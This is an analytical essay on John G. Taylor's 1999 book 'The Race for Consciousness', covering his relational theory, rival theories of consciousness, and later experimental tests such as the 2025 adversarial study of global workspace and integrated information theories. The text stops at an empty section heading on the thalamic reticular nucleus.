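# John G. Taylor's relational theory of consciousness in "The Race for Consciousness" (1999)

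## The book, its author and consciousness research as a race

*The Race for Consciousness* (1999), by John G. Taylor, is about how the brain produces conscious experience. Taylor, a British mathematical physicist who had turned to neural networks, surveys the theories of the time and adds his own, in which consciousness arises when the brain relates present input to stored memories. He proposed a first version, the relational mind model, in 1973, and calls the expanded version relational consciousness. The title comes from his description of the field as a race in which many scientists, with new equipment, are competing to reach a solution first.

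Taylor (1931–2012) started out in theoretical physics in 1956 and later worked on high-energy physics, black holes, quantum gravity and string theory, according to *In Memory of John G Taylor* (Cutsuridis and Hussain, 2013). He took a chair in applied mathematics at King's College London in 1971, founded a Centre for Neural Networks there in 1990 and directed it until he died. From 1996 to 1998 he was also a guest scientist at the research centre in Jülich, Germany, where he analysed brain images. Many British readers would have known him instead for endorsing the metal-bending of the performer Uri Geller in the 1970s. He looked for an electromagnetic explanation but found none, and in 1980 he published a book rejecting the paranormal altogether, as the blogger telescoper recounts in *R.I.P. Prof. John G. Taylor* (2012).

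Taylor arranges the seventeen chapters in five parts and means them to be read in order. He discusses what consciousness is and what would count as explaining it in chapters 1 to 3. In chapters 4 to 6 he describes brain imaging and neural networks, reviews earlier models and sketches his own. He covers the brain mechanisms in detail in chapters 7 to 11. In chapters 12 to 14 he sets out the theory's principles, asks where in the brain experience begins and tries to answer the hardest question. In the last three chapters he discusses sleep, drugs, brain injury and other special states, philosophers who doubt that any such theory can work, and experiments that could refute his own.

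### The terms

Two of the book's terms, "the hard problem" and "raw feels", come from philosophy. The hard problem is David Chalmers's name for the question of why any experience accompanies brain activity. He contrasts it with "easy" problems, such as how the brain sorts its inputs, directs attention or reports on its own states. Scientists can study each of these functions by looking for the mechanism that performs it, but experience has no obvious function, so it is unclear what mechanism to look for. Raw feels, which philosophers call qualia, are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.

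Taylor's theory also requires several kinds of memory. Preprocessing memory consists of learned connections that turn raw sensory signals into coded features. A kitten that grows up seeing only vertical lines cannot detect horizontal ones later, so experience evidently shapes even these early stages of processing. Semantic memory is general knowledge, such as the name of the US capital, held without any memory of learning it. Episodic memory covers events in one's own life, such as this morning's breakfast. Buffer working memory is a short-term store towards the back of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, where activity lasts one or two seconds.

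Taylor splits consciousness into three main components. Passive consciousness is perceiving, as when someone watches a sunset with no thought of themselves, and he places it mainly towards the back of the cortex. Active consciousness is deliberate thinking, which depends mainly on the frontal lobes and involves shutting out some sensory input. Self consciousness is awareness of oneself as the one having the experience. It also depends mainly on the frontal lobes, but draws on episodic memories stored further back. In chapter 2 Taylor doesn't make emotion a separate component because it colours all three, but by chapter 17 he lists it beside them.

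Taylor bases the split partly on clinical evidence. Patients with frontal damage lose the ability to plan, while those with damage at the back of the cortex lose a particular kind of sensation. He also draws on studies of animals and infants. Chimpanzees familiar with mirrors touched a spot of dye that experimenters had put on their faces, but gorillas did not. Children begin to recognise themselves in a mirror between sixteen and twenty-four months, long after they begin responding to sights and sounds. So perception can apparently exist without a sense of self. The mirror test is weak evidence of which animals have a sense of self, since an animal might fail it for lack of interest in its face. Taylor also concedes on page 26 that people may be reading their own experience into animals.

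### Two races that had a finish line

Taylor begins with horses (the Grand National comes up) and then turns to science, where, he says, competitors may use any technique or idea they like as long as the result works. He offers two models. One is Fermat's last theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than two. Andrew Wiles worked on it for years in secret, publishing a trickle of papers on other matters to put his colleagues off the scent, and had an accepted proof in 1995. The other is the discovery of the W and Z particles, which carry the weak nuclear force. Theorists had predicted roughly how heavy they should be, Carlo Rubbia persuaded the physics laboratory CERN to provide a machine that could make them, and the traces duly appeared. (Taylor calls the machine an electron-proton collider. It collided protons with antiprotons.)

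In both races, people knew what would count as winning before anyone had won. Mathematicians can check a proof, and they found a gap in Wiles's first one. Physicists knew what masses to look for. Consciousness research has no comparable criterion, and Taylor writes on page 9 that no one knows where the winning post is "or even if it exists". He proposes dividing the problem up, since brain damage shows that parts of consciousness can be lost separately. He acknowledges that if the problem comes in parts, there may be several winning posts, and the idea of a single race may have to be abandoned.

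Taylor answers on page 10 that the race has only one final winning post. Whoever finds what in the brain's activity "sparks consciousness into life" has solved the hard problem and won. He asks for a model that agrees with everything observable and also has features suggesting that a system built to its plan would have an inner life like ours. He accepts that nobody could ever prove the second part scientifically. In chapter 3 he uses introspection to exclude any model that could not possess the reported properties of raw feels, and leaves the final assessment to objective data. This is a reasonable way to run a research programme, but it makes the finish different in kind from Wiles's or Rubbia's, because two researchers could agree on all the data and still disagree about whether anyone had won.

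In his 2002 review of *The Race for Consciousness*, the philosopher Paul Bohan Broderick thought the race metaphor was a poor choice. In his view, a race needs competitors who know of each other and share both a goal and a general approach. Consciousness researchers know of each other, but he did not think they shared a goal, because he saw several problems of consciousness that differ in difficulty and are partly independent. He also didn't see anyone about to pull ahead. He suggested the metaphor of a tour instead, with a great deal to see along the way, and recommended the book on those terms.

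Taylor can treat the many problems as obstacles in the race, but the lack of an agreed goal is harder for him to deal with. Some of the people he counts as competitors reject the goal he sets. Chalmers thinks that the methods Taylor relies on cannot reach it, and Daniel Dennett denies that there are any qualia to explain. Broderick adds that Taylor replaces the hard problem with an easier one without saying so. Broderick seems right about the metaphor, at least, since the people Taylor describes started at the same time but are not all pursuing the same goal.

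### Why Taylor thought the race had started

In Taylor's view, new equipment had changed the study of consciousness by the 1990s. Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) detect the brain's electric and magnetic fields from outside the skull. Positron emission tomography (PET) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) track blood flow and oxygen uptake. Earlier researchers who recorded from inside working brains had mostly put electrodes into animals, which cannot describe what they experience. Psychologists could question people but saw little of what their brains were doing. With the new machines, researchers could observe a person's brain while the person performed a task and reported on it. Taylor thought this gave science its first chance to connect brain measurements with people's reports.

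Theory had advanced as well. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in the 1940s that a network of very simple model neurons can carry out any logical computation, and by the 1990s researchers were building models of particular brain regions and even crude models of the whole brain. Attitudes had also changed. Taylor recalls that psychologists in the early 1970s opposed the deliberate study of consciousness; in October 1997, 23,000 brain scientists attended a conference in New Orleans. These developments are good evidence that consciousness had become researchable, but weaker evidence that anyone was close to explaining it. A scanner shows where and when brain activity occurs, and Chalmers's question would remain even if all of that activity were mapped.

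Taylor says in chapter 1 that anything goes, but in chapter 3 (pages 46 to 48) he sets three rules. First, a model of consciousness should take as much guidance as possible from psychology, recordings of brain activity and the anatomy of the brain's connections. Second, researchers should test the model until it fails, following the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. Newton's mechanics failed such tests in atomic physics, and a better theory replaced it. Third, researchers should keep a global view for as long as they can, because Taylor thinks that someone who begins by modelling a single neuron in full detail will lose sight of how whole regions work together.

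The first rule puts some entrants at a disadvantage from the start, above all those who look for consciousness in quantum physics. Taylor justifies it with clinical cases. In one, a 43-year-old man tried to kill his wife and daughter with a butcher's knife after six months of headaches, blurred vision and a changed personality. Doctors found a tumour under his right frontal lobe, pressing on the limbic system, which is central to emotion. After surgeons removed it, he regained his even temper and went back to work. Taylor concludes from such cases that consciousness depends solely on brain activity. The cases do show that it depends heavily on the brain, but they don't establish "solely", because someone who believes that experience is a separate thing governed by brain activity would have expected the same recovery.

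### Human, animal or machine

In a table in chapter 3, Taylor compares the advantages and drawbacks of looking for consciousness in humans, animals and machines. Humans can describe their inner experience, but researchers can rarely put electrodes inside their skulls. Researchers can do many experiments on animal brains, but animals cannot report their inner experience. A machine would be the most convenient subject, since its makers could build it directly if they knew the relevant principles. In 1999 those principles were unknown, and there was no conscious machine to provide data or reports.

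Taylor starts with humans because the goal of the race is to explain inner experience, and humans certainly have it and can say what it is like. A machine's report of consciousness would be suspect. A tape recorder can play "I am conscious" over and over, and Taylor says that finding a criterion to rule out such cases is not trivial.

The case against animals is less clear-cut than Taylor's table suggests. In chapter 2 he describes an experiment in which rats learned to press one of four levers depending on whether they had just been washing their faces, rearing up, walking or standing still, and he treats this as animals reporting on their own experience. The text of chapter 3 allows them a "limited form of report", although the table allows them none. The rats could have learned the task without experiencing anything, which is probably why he gives such evidence little weight when choosing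 a target. He does keep animals as a second source of clues.

Taylor returns to machines at the end of the book, in chapter 17, where he expects industry to pay for truly intelligent ones. He asks what legal protection conscious machines should have and what safeguards would keep them from becoming so intelligent that they endanger humanity, but he leaves both questions to the next century.

### What became of the optimism

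The phrase "unparalleled optimism" appears on the book's jacket, and other researchers were optimistic too. On page 14 Taylor quotes Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who wrote in 1996 that researchers might, with luck, "glimpse the outline of the solution" by 2000. Crick's collaborator, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, made a more modest prediction in June 1998. In a bar in Bremen, during a conference on consciousness, he bet Chalmers a case of wine that within 25 years someone would find a specific signature of consciousness in the brain.

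Koch and Chalmers both later lost the exact terms of their bet. The journalist Per Snaprud, who had interviewed Chalmers the day after they made it, found his tape of the interview and published the terms in New Scientist (2018). The signature had to be a small set of neurons with a short list of intrinsic properties, probably fewer than ten, such as a pattern of firing or the activity of certain genes. By 2018 Koch favoured a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex. Chalmers objected that its supposed importance lay in how the neurons were connected, which is a property of a network and so not intrinsic to any neuron. Koch agreed that he was unlikely to win.

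Koch and Chalmers settled the bet in June 2023 on a stage at New York University. John Horgan, who was in the audience, describes the evening in Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled*. The bet required clear evidence, and Chalmers remarked that it was clear that things were not clear. Koch fetched the wine he owed, then renewed the bet for another 25 years.

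Koch's failure to find the particular signature he had bet on counts little against Taylor, who never looked for a special kind of neuron and expected the answer to lie in activity across connected regions. But the bet was only about finding a correlate, a brain state that reliably goes with experience. Chalmers told New Scientist that a correlate is still not an explanation, so Taylor's goal of explaining consciousness is further off than the one Koch failed to reach.

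Two leading network theories have also had predictions fail. Researchers presented a test of them on the evening of the settlement, and Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the full results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Supporters of both theories had agreed in advance what each predicted. The team then showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes while recording their brain activity with MRI, MEG or, in 34 patients, electrodes inside the skull. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, expected regions at the back of the cortex to stay synchronised for as long as a picture was in view, but they did not. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory, which ties consciousness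 to the broadcasting of information across the brain, expected a burst of frontal activity when a picture vanished, but this was mostly missing.

Other predictions of each theory held up. Ferrante and colleagues also point out that theorists can respond to bad results by changing where in the brain the process happens while keeping the mathematical or computational core. So a theory can fail a demanding test of the kind Taylor wanted without being abandoned. Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, who both worked on the study, wrote in The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) that the field had reached an impasse, and they are suspicious of the common assumption that waking experience is a continuous stream. The number of theories has also grown. A 2022 review listed 22 theories based in the biology of the brain, and in 2024 Robert Kuhn, who counted more broadly,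 found more than 200, according to ScienceAlert.

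## The rival theories Taylor surveys

Taylor surveys rival theories in chapter 5 (pages 99 to 120). He starts with models that psychologists and philosophers draw as boxes and arrows. Each box stands for a function, such as storing a memory or choosing an action, and the modeller leaves open how neurons perform it. He puts these models first because he thinks anyone who models neurons should know what the neurons are supposed to achieve. He then covers models of the brain itself and ends with quantum physics. He finds ideas he can use in almost every approach except the quantum one.

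### Boxes and arrows

The philosopher Jerry Fodor separated input analysers, which each handle one kind of signal, from central systems, which form beliefs by drawing on anything a person knows. Because central systems draw on so much, he doubted that neuroscientists would find matching brain structures, and he expected little from a neuropsychology of thought. Taylor keeps the distinction between local and global processing but rejects Fodor's pessimism, because brain scans had begun to show how regions work together during a task.

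The psychologists Norman and Shallice (1980), in *Attention to Action*, proposed two levels of control over behaviour. People carry out familiar actions by running schemas, or learned routines. When schemas compete, a process called contention scheduling selects among them without deliberate thought. A supervisory attentional system can bias the selection, and people need it for actions that are new, badly learned or dangerous, or that require planning.

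Taylor describes the supervisory system as a back-up for when contention scheduling fails, either because two schemas tie or because none fits. This is a little narrower than Norman and Shallice's original account. They would expect supervision even when a driver on an icy road has a suitable schema for braking, because a mistake could be fatal. Taylor values the model because it helps explain what people with frontal damage lose, and he later gives the frontal lobes a similar controlling role in his own theory.

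Taylor treats the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace as the most important of the box models. Baars supposes that the brain contains many specialist processors, which work unconsciously and at the same time. They compete to put messages into a shared workspace, but can cooperate to strengthen a message. The workspace broadcasts the messages that get in to all the other specialists, and these messages are the contents of consciousness. Baars thinks the workspace is mainly useful for solving problems that no specialist can solve alone.

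Taylor adopts the ideas of competition and the global view. He also cites the neurophysiologist Walter Freeman, who suggested, based on EEG recordings, that consciousness brings an animal's whole store of knowledge into play at every moment. Taylor counts this as strong support for his own model (page 105), but the support is weaker than he claims, because Freeman says in the quoted passage that he is speculating.

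By then Taylor had already tried to merge his theory with Baars's. In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Consciousness*, Baars, Newman and Taylor (1998) argued that they were working within substantially the same framework. Taylor had written mathematical papers on networks of neurons involved in consciousness, while Baars and the neuroscientist James Newman had studied the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and its links with the cortex. They thought both lines of work pointed to a mechanism much like the global workspace. They called the workspace relational because it continuously mediates between input and memory. They also saw a wider consensus forming that included Crick and Koch, Edelman, and Gray, all of whom Taylor presented as competitors a year later in *The Race for Consciousness*.

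Broadcasting and comparison with memory are compatible, but neither implies the other. A brain could broadcast a message without comparing it with anything, and one region could compare input with memory without broadcasting the result. So evidence for broadcasting isn't by itself evidence for Taylor's claim about memory.

The philosopher John Pollock (spelled "Pollack" in the book) planned a conscious machine called Oscar. It would have sensors for the outside world, a second set of sensors to monitor the first, and a top layer to monitor the second. Pollock held that Oscar would experience a feeling when the top layer was active. Taylor repeats an objection based on blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond correctly to things they say they can't see. They can learn to do this without visual awareness, whereas Oscar would need a conscious level of processing to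 change its responses. Taylor still thinks self-monitoring is a sensible way to give a machine self-recognition.

### Models of the brain

Some researchers hoped to evolve or train an artificial brain instead of designing one. Hugo de Garis, for example, planned to build a kitten's brain with up to a billion artificial nerve cells by 2005. Taylor thought such projects would take far too long without guidance from brain science, and he called the chance of consciousness emerging from training one huge, unstructured network "incredibly remote" (page 109).

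The engineer Igor Aleksander also worked with artificial networks, but he had a definite idea of what a conscious state would be. A network with feedback can settle into a stable pattern of activity, called an attractor. Aleksander suggested that a network has an artificial experience of an object when it settles into the pattern for that object. If it does so without any input, he suggested, it is imagining or dreaming. Lionel Tarassenko replied that talk of a machine dreaming was "just anthropomorphic gloss". Taylor quotes this criticism but keeps the idea of attractors, because they last and he thinks lasting activity may be one of the cornerstones of consciousness.

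Taylor finds Gerald Edelman's theory the closest to his own. Edelman proposed that primary consciousness, the basic awareness of a scene, arises from continual two-way, or "re-entrant", signalling between current perception and a memory that links categories of things with their value to the animal. He added that experience selects among varied groups of neurons, much as natural selection acts on organisms, and so fits each brain to its owner's needs. Taylor points out on page 112 that he had suggested something similar over twenty years earlier. He had presented his version at a seminar in Tübingen in 1973, so the resemblance is probably a coincidence.

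Taylor objects that re-entrance is too general. He quotes Crick's remark that it is hard to find a path in the brain that is *not* re-entrant. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe needed to store new memories of events, is full of re-entrant loops, yet people who lose it can still see and hear. Taylor's own theory is open to a similar objection, because nearly everything the brain does draws on connections shaped by the past. He therefore has to say which relations to memory produce consciousness and where in the brain this happens.

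Crick and Koch started from the binding problem, the question of how people see one object when the brain codes its shape, colour and motion separately. Binding sometimes fails. Someone who glimpses a red square and a green circle may report a red circle and a green square, and one stroke patient saw the red of a woman's dress as a patch across her face. In 1990 Crick and Koch proposed that the neurons coding an object's features are bound together by firing in step, about forty times a second, and that the bound object then enters working memory.

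Researchers had found these oscillations in the visual cortex of cats, sometimes in step between cells in opposite hemispheres. But the cats were under anaesthetic, so the oscillations can't be enough for consciousness. Researchers also found little sign of them in awake monkeys, and Koch described the evidence that they did anything there as "slim, very slim". By 1994 Crick found it hard to believe that vivid experience depended on such noisy activity, and he turned to signals that reverberate between the thalamus and the cortex. Taylor leaves the question of the oscillations open (page 114) and uses the idea of reverberation in his own theory.

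### Gray's comparator and the argument from amnesia

The psychologist Jeffrey Gray proposed in 1995 that the contents of consciousness are the outputs of a comparator, a system that checks from moment to moment whether the world matches a prediction. He located the comparator in and around the hippocampus. The predictions come from past experience, so Gray, like Edelman and Taylor, makes consciousness depend on relating the present to the past.

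Taylor bases his objection on patients whose hippocampus was removed to stop severe epilepsy. Afterwards they could not store new memories of events, and they had also lost memories from some years before the operation. In chapter 15 (page 303), Taylor describes how such a patient fails to recognise a visitor who has been out of the room for a minute or two, and complains that the face in the mirror ought to look younger. Yet the patient's short-term memory and intelligence are intact, and someone meeting him for the first time might notice nothing wrong. If conscious contents were the outputs of a comparator in the hippocampus, this patient should have none.

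Dennett (1995) reports in *Overworking the Hippocampus* that the physiologist Benjamin Libet had told Gray that destroying the comparator's site ought to impair consciousness, and that Gray himself called this prediction "apparently false". Gray adjusted the hypothesis several times, but Dennett thought the adjustments conceded the point.

The amnesia argument works well against where Gray places the comparator, but less well against the idea of comparison, since other parts of the brain might do the comparing. Dennett saw good grounds for looking for many comparators. Newman (1995), in *Reticular-thalamic activation of the cortex generates conscious contents*, likewise thought that Gray had found a key contributor to awareness but hadn't explained how its contents arise. Taylor keeps prediction and mismatch in his own theory, especially for self consciousness. The amnesia argument also limits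 his theory. If people who have lost years of episodic memories and can't form new ones still perceive normally, he has to base passive consciousness on other kinds of memory.

Dennett had a more general objection to Gray. He allowed that the brain may contain bottlenecks, but denied that a message could become conscious just by arriving at one. Appreciating a message takes the abilities of a large system, so whether it becomes conscious depends on how later processes deal with it, in whatever order. This objection follows from *Consciousness Explained* (1991), in which Dennett argued that the brain has no "Cartesian theater" where everything comes together for an inner audience. He proposed that "multiple drafts" of what is happening exist at once in different places, under constant revision, and that some kind of competition among them produces the impression of unity.

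Taylor calls Dennett's book a tour de force and agrees with its claims about multiple sites and competition. But he objects on pages 116 and 117 that the drafts can't be spread over the whole brain, because consciousness is more likely to begin in some regions than in others. He also objects that Dennett doesn't explain how activity at those special sites adds consciousness. Dennett would reject the assumption that it adds anything. If being conscious of something consists in what the brain goes on to do with it, there is nothing to add at the site, and better scans of it wouldn't settle the disagreement.

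### Quantum theories

Many quantum theorists of consciousness start from mathematics. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some people, most famously the physicist Roger Penrose, have concluded that human mathematicians can see truths that no computer could reach, and have looked to physics for an explanation. Taylor says that logicians now agree this conclusion is mistaken (page 117), and most do, but Penrose disagrees. Taylor also finds it strange to look for something noncomputable in quantum mechanics, which is random but computable. Penrose accepts that existing quantum mechanics is computable, which is why he wants a new theory that connects it with gravity.

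Taylor then gives two physical arguments against quantum theories of consciousness. First, the uncertainty that quantum effects introduce when a chemical signal crosses a synapse, the gap between two neurons, is less than a millionth of the nonquantum effects. Second, a quantum theory of consciousness needs many particles over a region of brain to act as a single coherent state, and Taylor says such states exist only at very low temperatures. Neurons can't fire when they are that cold, so the theory would connect consciousness with inactive regions. But brain scans show that consciousness is associated with active regions, and patients who lose those regions lose the corresponding experience.

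Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff place the quantum states inside neurons, in protein tubes called microtubules, so the argument about size, which concerns synapses, doesn't apply. On temperature, defenders point out that coherence can survive warmth if something keeps supplying energy, as in a laser at room temperature. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that heat would destroy coherence in a microtubule within about a ten-trillionth of a second. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled the wrong arrangement, and they raised the estimate to between a hundred-thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a second.

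Even the longer time is only about a tenth as long as a nerve impulse lasts, although Hameroff's group argued that conditions inside the cell could extend it. Taylor overstated the temperature argument, but he was right to rank these theories low. Their defenders still have to show that experience depends on such states.

### Taylor's verdict

At the end of the book (pages 351 and 352), Taylor lists the ideas he combined in his own theory, including Baars's workspace, Edelman's feedback, the resonance between thalamus and cortex, and lasting activity in attractors. He doesn't mention Gray or Dennett there. On page 120, he judges that the models have brought progress on some of the easy problems of consciousness but little on the hard one, and he says that most of their proponents admit this.

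Taylor partly built this verdict into the chapter. On page 100 he says that nobody has yet proposed a solution to the hard problem and postpones discussing it, so he reads every model as an answer to an easy problem. That is fair to Norman and Shallice, who wanted to explain the control of action, but less fair to Edelman and Gray, who both set out to explain how conscious experience arises. Dennett thinks it "bizarre" to claim that science could never clear up the last of the mystery, so he wouldn't regard the missing solution as a defect.

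The verdict still seems right on Taylor's own terms. Even if the brain does broadcast a message or match it against a prediction, nobody has explained why this should feel like anything. But the same is true of relating a message to memory, so Taylor needs more than his general thesis to do better than his rivals.

Theorists still disagree about what they are explaining. Cariani and Baker (2026) write in *Organizational closure through regenerative signaling as a possible basis for conscious awareness* that workspace theorists focus on how information becomes available for use and report, while integrated information theorists try to explain experience itself, and that this difference confuses comparisons between the two theories. They add a theory of their own, in which awareness depends on loops of neurons that keep regenerating their signals, so Edelman's idea of re-entrant circuits evidently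 still attracts theorists.

### The main rivals since 1999

Of the models in chapter 5, Baars's has probably lasted best. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed it into global neuronal workspace theory. According to *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (2020), when something becomes conscious, activity in a network suddenly "ignites", and feedback amplifies and sustains that activity so that specialist processors across the brain can use the information.

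Integrated information theory, the main competitor to global workspace theory, came after Taylor's book. Giulio Tononi, who had worked with Edelman, introduced it in 2004, and Koch later supported it. Tononi measures a network's influence on itself with a quantity called phi, which he expects to be highest towards the back of the cortex for anatomical reasons.

In the 2025 test of the two theories by Ferrante and colleagues, participants watched for a few target pictures in a long series. Each picture stayed on screen for between half a second and one and a half seconds. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data.

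Ferrante and colleagues looked for brain activity that would show what a person was seeing. In patients with implanted electrodes, a computer program could tell faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy from activity at the back of the cortex, and with about 70 per cent from the front. It could also tell which way a face was turned from activity at the back, but not from the front, although people could plainly see it. This is awkward for workspace theorists, who expect the frontal lobes to help broadcast everything a person is conscious of. Ferrante and colleagues suggest that the frontal lobes may broadcast only some contents, such as abstract categories.

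Supporters of integrated information theory expected the activity at the back of the cortex to last as long as the picture did. Only 25 of 657 electrodes there showed this pattern, but that was enough to pass the test agreed in advance. None of the 655 frontal electrodes showed the two bursts that workspace supporters had predicted, one when a picture appeared and one when it disappeared. Weak equipment is an unlikely explanation, since 123 of them did respond when a picture appeared.

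The results on connections between regions are harder to interpret. Integrated information theory's prediction about synchrony between early visual areas and the areas that specialise in faces or objects failed. The team found this synchrony only briefly and at lower frequencies than predicted, which Ferrante and colleagues consider the most direct challenge to the theory. However, the patients had just 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 at the front of the brain. The workspace supporters' prediction of a link between specialised areas and the frontal lobes also failed on the agreed measure, although an exploratory analysis with another measure found one at about the right time.

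Other theorists share some of these predictions. Higher-order theorists think that a state is conscious when the brain represents it in a further state. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) points out that some of them also expect the frontal lobes to supply what people see, so the missing detail there counts against them as well. The test did not include Taylor's theory. He places perceiving mainly at the back of the cortex, so the richer visual detail there fits his theory, but it fits several rival theories equally well.

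Ferrante and colleagues had no recordings from single neurons, which animal experiments could supply. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Those experiments will have a drawback that Taylor noted in 1999: the animals can't say what they experience.

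## How Taylor's theory works: memory, competition and the brain

Taylor's thesis (chapter 6, page 125) is that sensory input evokes memories of related past experiences, sometimes unconsciously, and that the mixture of input and memories determines what a person is conscious of. Someone who looks at a blue sky, for example, has the experience they do because of their stored memories of blue skies.

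The thesis is partly a reply to the philosopher Owen Flanagan, who asked what makes a pattern of firing neurons love of Adrienne rather than love of modern art. Taylor thinks nobody could tell from the pattern alone. The answer has to include the person's history, because the present firing gets its meaning by overlapping with the firing during earlier meetings with Adrienne. The brain stores these relations in the strengths of the connections between neurons. But a relation such as similarity isn't itself brain activity, and Taylor hopes this will explain why the mind seems insubstantial even though it depends entirely on the brain.

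Taylor states his thesis in different ways that aren't equivalent. He says that memories determine the *content* of consciousness, and also that consciousness *arises* from comparing present activity with stored past activity. The claim about content is weaker. Taylor says cognitive scientists find the thesis obviously true when someone rephrases it as an interaction between incoming signals and what the brain already knows, but they could accept that and still think something else makes the content conscious. Taylor needs the stronger claim, that consciousness arises from the comparison, to address the hard problem, but most of his evidence is about content.

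### From three nets to a competition

Taylor's 1973 design has three networks, W, E and D. W encodes the input unconsciously. The encoded input then excites episodic memories in E. D combines the outputs of W and E and reaches a decision. If someone meets a dog, for instance, W would encode its shape and colour, E would supply the memory of being bitten by a similar dog, and D would combine the two to reach a decision about this dog.

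In the 1999 version, Taylor counts semantic memory as part of W and adds to E a memory of how good or bad things turned out. He also describes D in much more detail, as a set of competitions between brain activities. Passive consciousness depends on preprocessing and semantic memory. Active consciousness depends on working memories in the frontal lobes, where activity can last twenty seconds or more, and on memories of plans and goals. Self consciousness depends on episodic memory.

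Taylor's most detailed example is the word "palm", which can mean a tree or part of the hand. He supposes that semantic memory has a separate node for each meaning. For simplicity, each node is a single model neuron, though he thinks the brain uses many cells for each word. When someone reads "palm", both nodes become equally active. They don't inhibit each other, and their activity soon fades.

Both nodes meanwhile excite matching nodes in a buffer working memory, in this case the phonological store, which holds the sounds of words. Activity lasts longer there, and nodes with incompatible meanings inhibit each other. If the person has just read "tree", the node for that word is still active and helps the tree meaning of "palm" win. Taylor assumes that the person becomes conscious of a meaning when its node in the buffer reaches a critical level of activity.

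### Marcel's experiment

Taylor's main evidence for this account is an experiment that the psychologist Anthony Marcel published in 1980. Marcel showed people a series of letter strings and asked them to decide as fast as possible whether the last one was a word. In some trials the series was "tree", "palm", "wrist". When people consciously saw "palm", they were slow to respond to "wrist", as if they had only the tree in mind. When Marcel masked "palm" so that they weren't aware of it, they responded to "wrist" faster. He concluded that both meanings of "palm" had been active unconsciously.

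In Taylor's model, an unseen "palm" speeds up the response because the hand meaning slightly excites the buffer's node for "wrist". A consciously seen "palm" slows it down because the winning tree meaning inhibits that node. With two adjustable numbers, the model closely matches seven of the changes in reaction time that Marcel measured. Most theories of consciousness in chapter 5 could not match them as well.

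People in the experiment were unaware of "palm" only in the sense that they said they hadn't seen it. Taylor distinguishes this from a stricter threshold, below which people can't guess above chance whether anything was there, and he accepts that words below that threshold have no effect. So his argument depends on trusting people's reports that they saw nothing.

Taylor gives other evidence that people can process meaning without awareness. A word shown briefly just outside the centre of gaze can speed up a decision about a related word, but only if the second word follows within about 200 milliseconds. This short time limit also fits his claim that activity fades much faster in semantic memory than in the buffer. Some stroke patients who are unaware of one side of what they see respond faster to a picture of a mouse on that side if a picture of a hen has appeared there first.

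Taylor also cites experiments in which people named pictures while hearing distracting words. When the picture showed a sheep, hearing "goat" delayed people only if it came before the picture, whereas "sheet" interfered when it came at the same time. The linguist Willem Levelt concluded that a word's meaning becomes active before its sound. These experiments are weaker support for Taylor's order of stages, because a speaker has to know what the picture shows before finding its name, while a reader might get the sound of a word first.

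Together, these results are good evidence that the brain processes several meanings unconsciously and then selects one. But none of them shows that the selected meaning becomes conscious *because* its node reaches a critical level. Taylor assumes this in his model, though on page 190 he still asks whether a node has to reach a particular level or only beat the others.

### Competition between the senses

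The phonological store holds only words. Other buffers hold objects, positions and sensations of touch. Taylor thinks they also compete, because a person can attend to only about one object at a time. But the buffers can be far apart, and the cortex's long-distance fibres excite their targets. So Taylor needs some other way for activity in one buffer to suppress activity in another.

His main candidate is the nucleus reticularis thalami (NRT), a sheet of inhibitory cells two or three cells thick that covers much of the thalamus. Fibres running in both directions between the thalamus and the cortex pass through the sheet and give off branches that excite its cells. Taylor supposes that NRT cells inhibit one another, partly through unusual connections that run directly from one cell's dendrites (its receiving branches) to another's.

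Taylor compares activity in the NRT to heat in an iron bar, except that it flows in the opposite direction, from less active regions to more active ones. He calls this negative diffusion. It comes from inhibition between neighbouring cells. Suppose a cell in a row has activity *u*, its two neighbours have activities *u*₁ and *u*₂, and each neighbour inhibits it with strength *k*. The cell's input from them is −*k*(*u*₁ + *u*₂), which equals −2*ku* − *k*(*u*₁ + *u*₂ − 2*u*). In an iron bar, where *u* stands for temperature, a point warms at a rate proportional to +(*u*₁ + *u*₂ − 2*u*), so the sign is reversed. If the inhibition is strong enough, small differences between cells grow, and an evenly active sheet breaks up into peaks and troughs. The differences stop growing because neurons have a maximum firing rate.

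In Taylor's model, the strongest input determines where the peaks form. NRT cells at a peak then suppress inhibitory cells in the thalamus that were holding back that input, so more of it reaches the cortex. The NRT also directly inhibits the thalamic cells that carry the input, so this works only if suppressing the inhibitory cells has the larger effect. The model doesn't always produce a single winner. In a simulation by Taylor and his student Farrukh Alavi, three of five inputs got through (page 354), which is a problem if the competition is supposed to explain why consciousness is unified.

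On page 144 Taylor calls the NRT's role in this competition "purely a working hypothesis". Two findings gave it some indirect support. The NRT generates waves of activity across the cortex during sleep, and in one MEG study, a click set off a wave below the cortex and then a similar one in the cortex about three milliseconds later. Taylor suggests that the competition might instead work through long-distance fibres that excite local inhibitory cells in the cortex, or through inhibitory cells in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. He admits that he can't say why the cortical mechanism should matter less than the NRT.

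### What later anatomy says about the NRT

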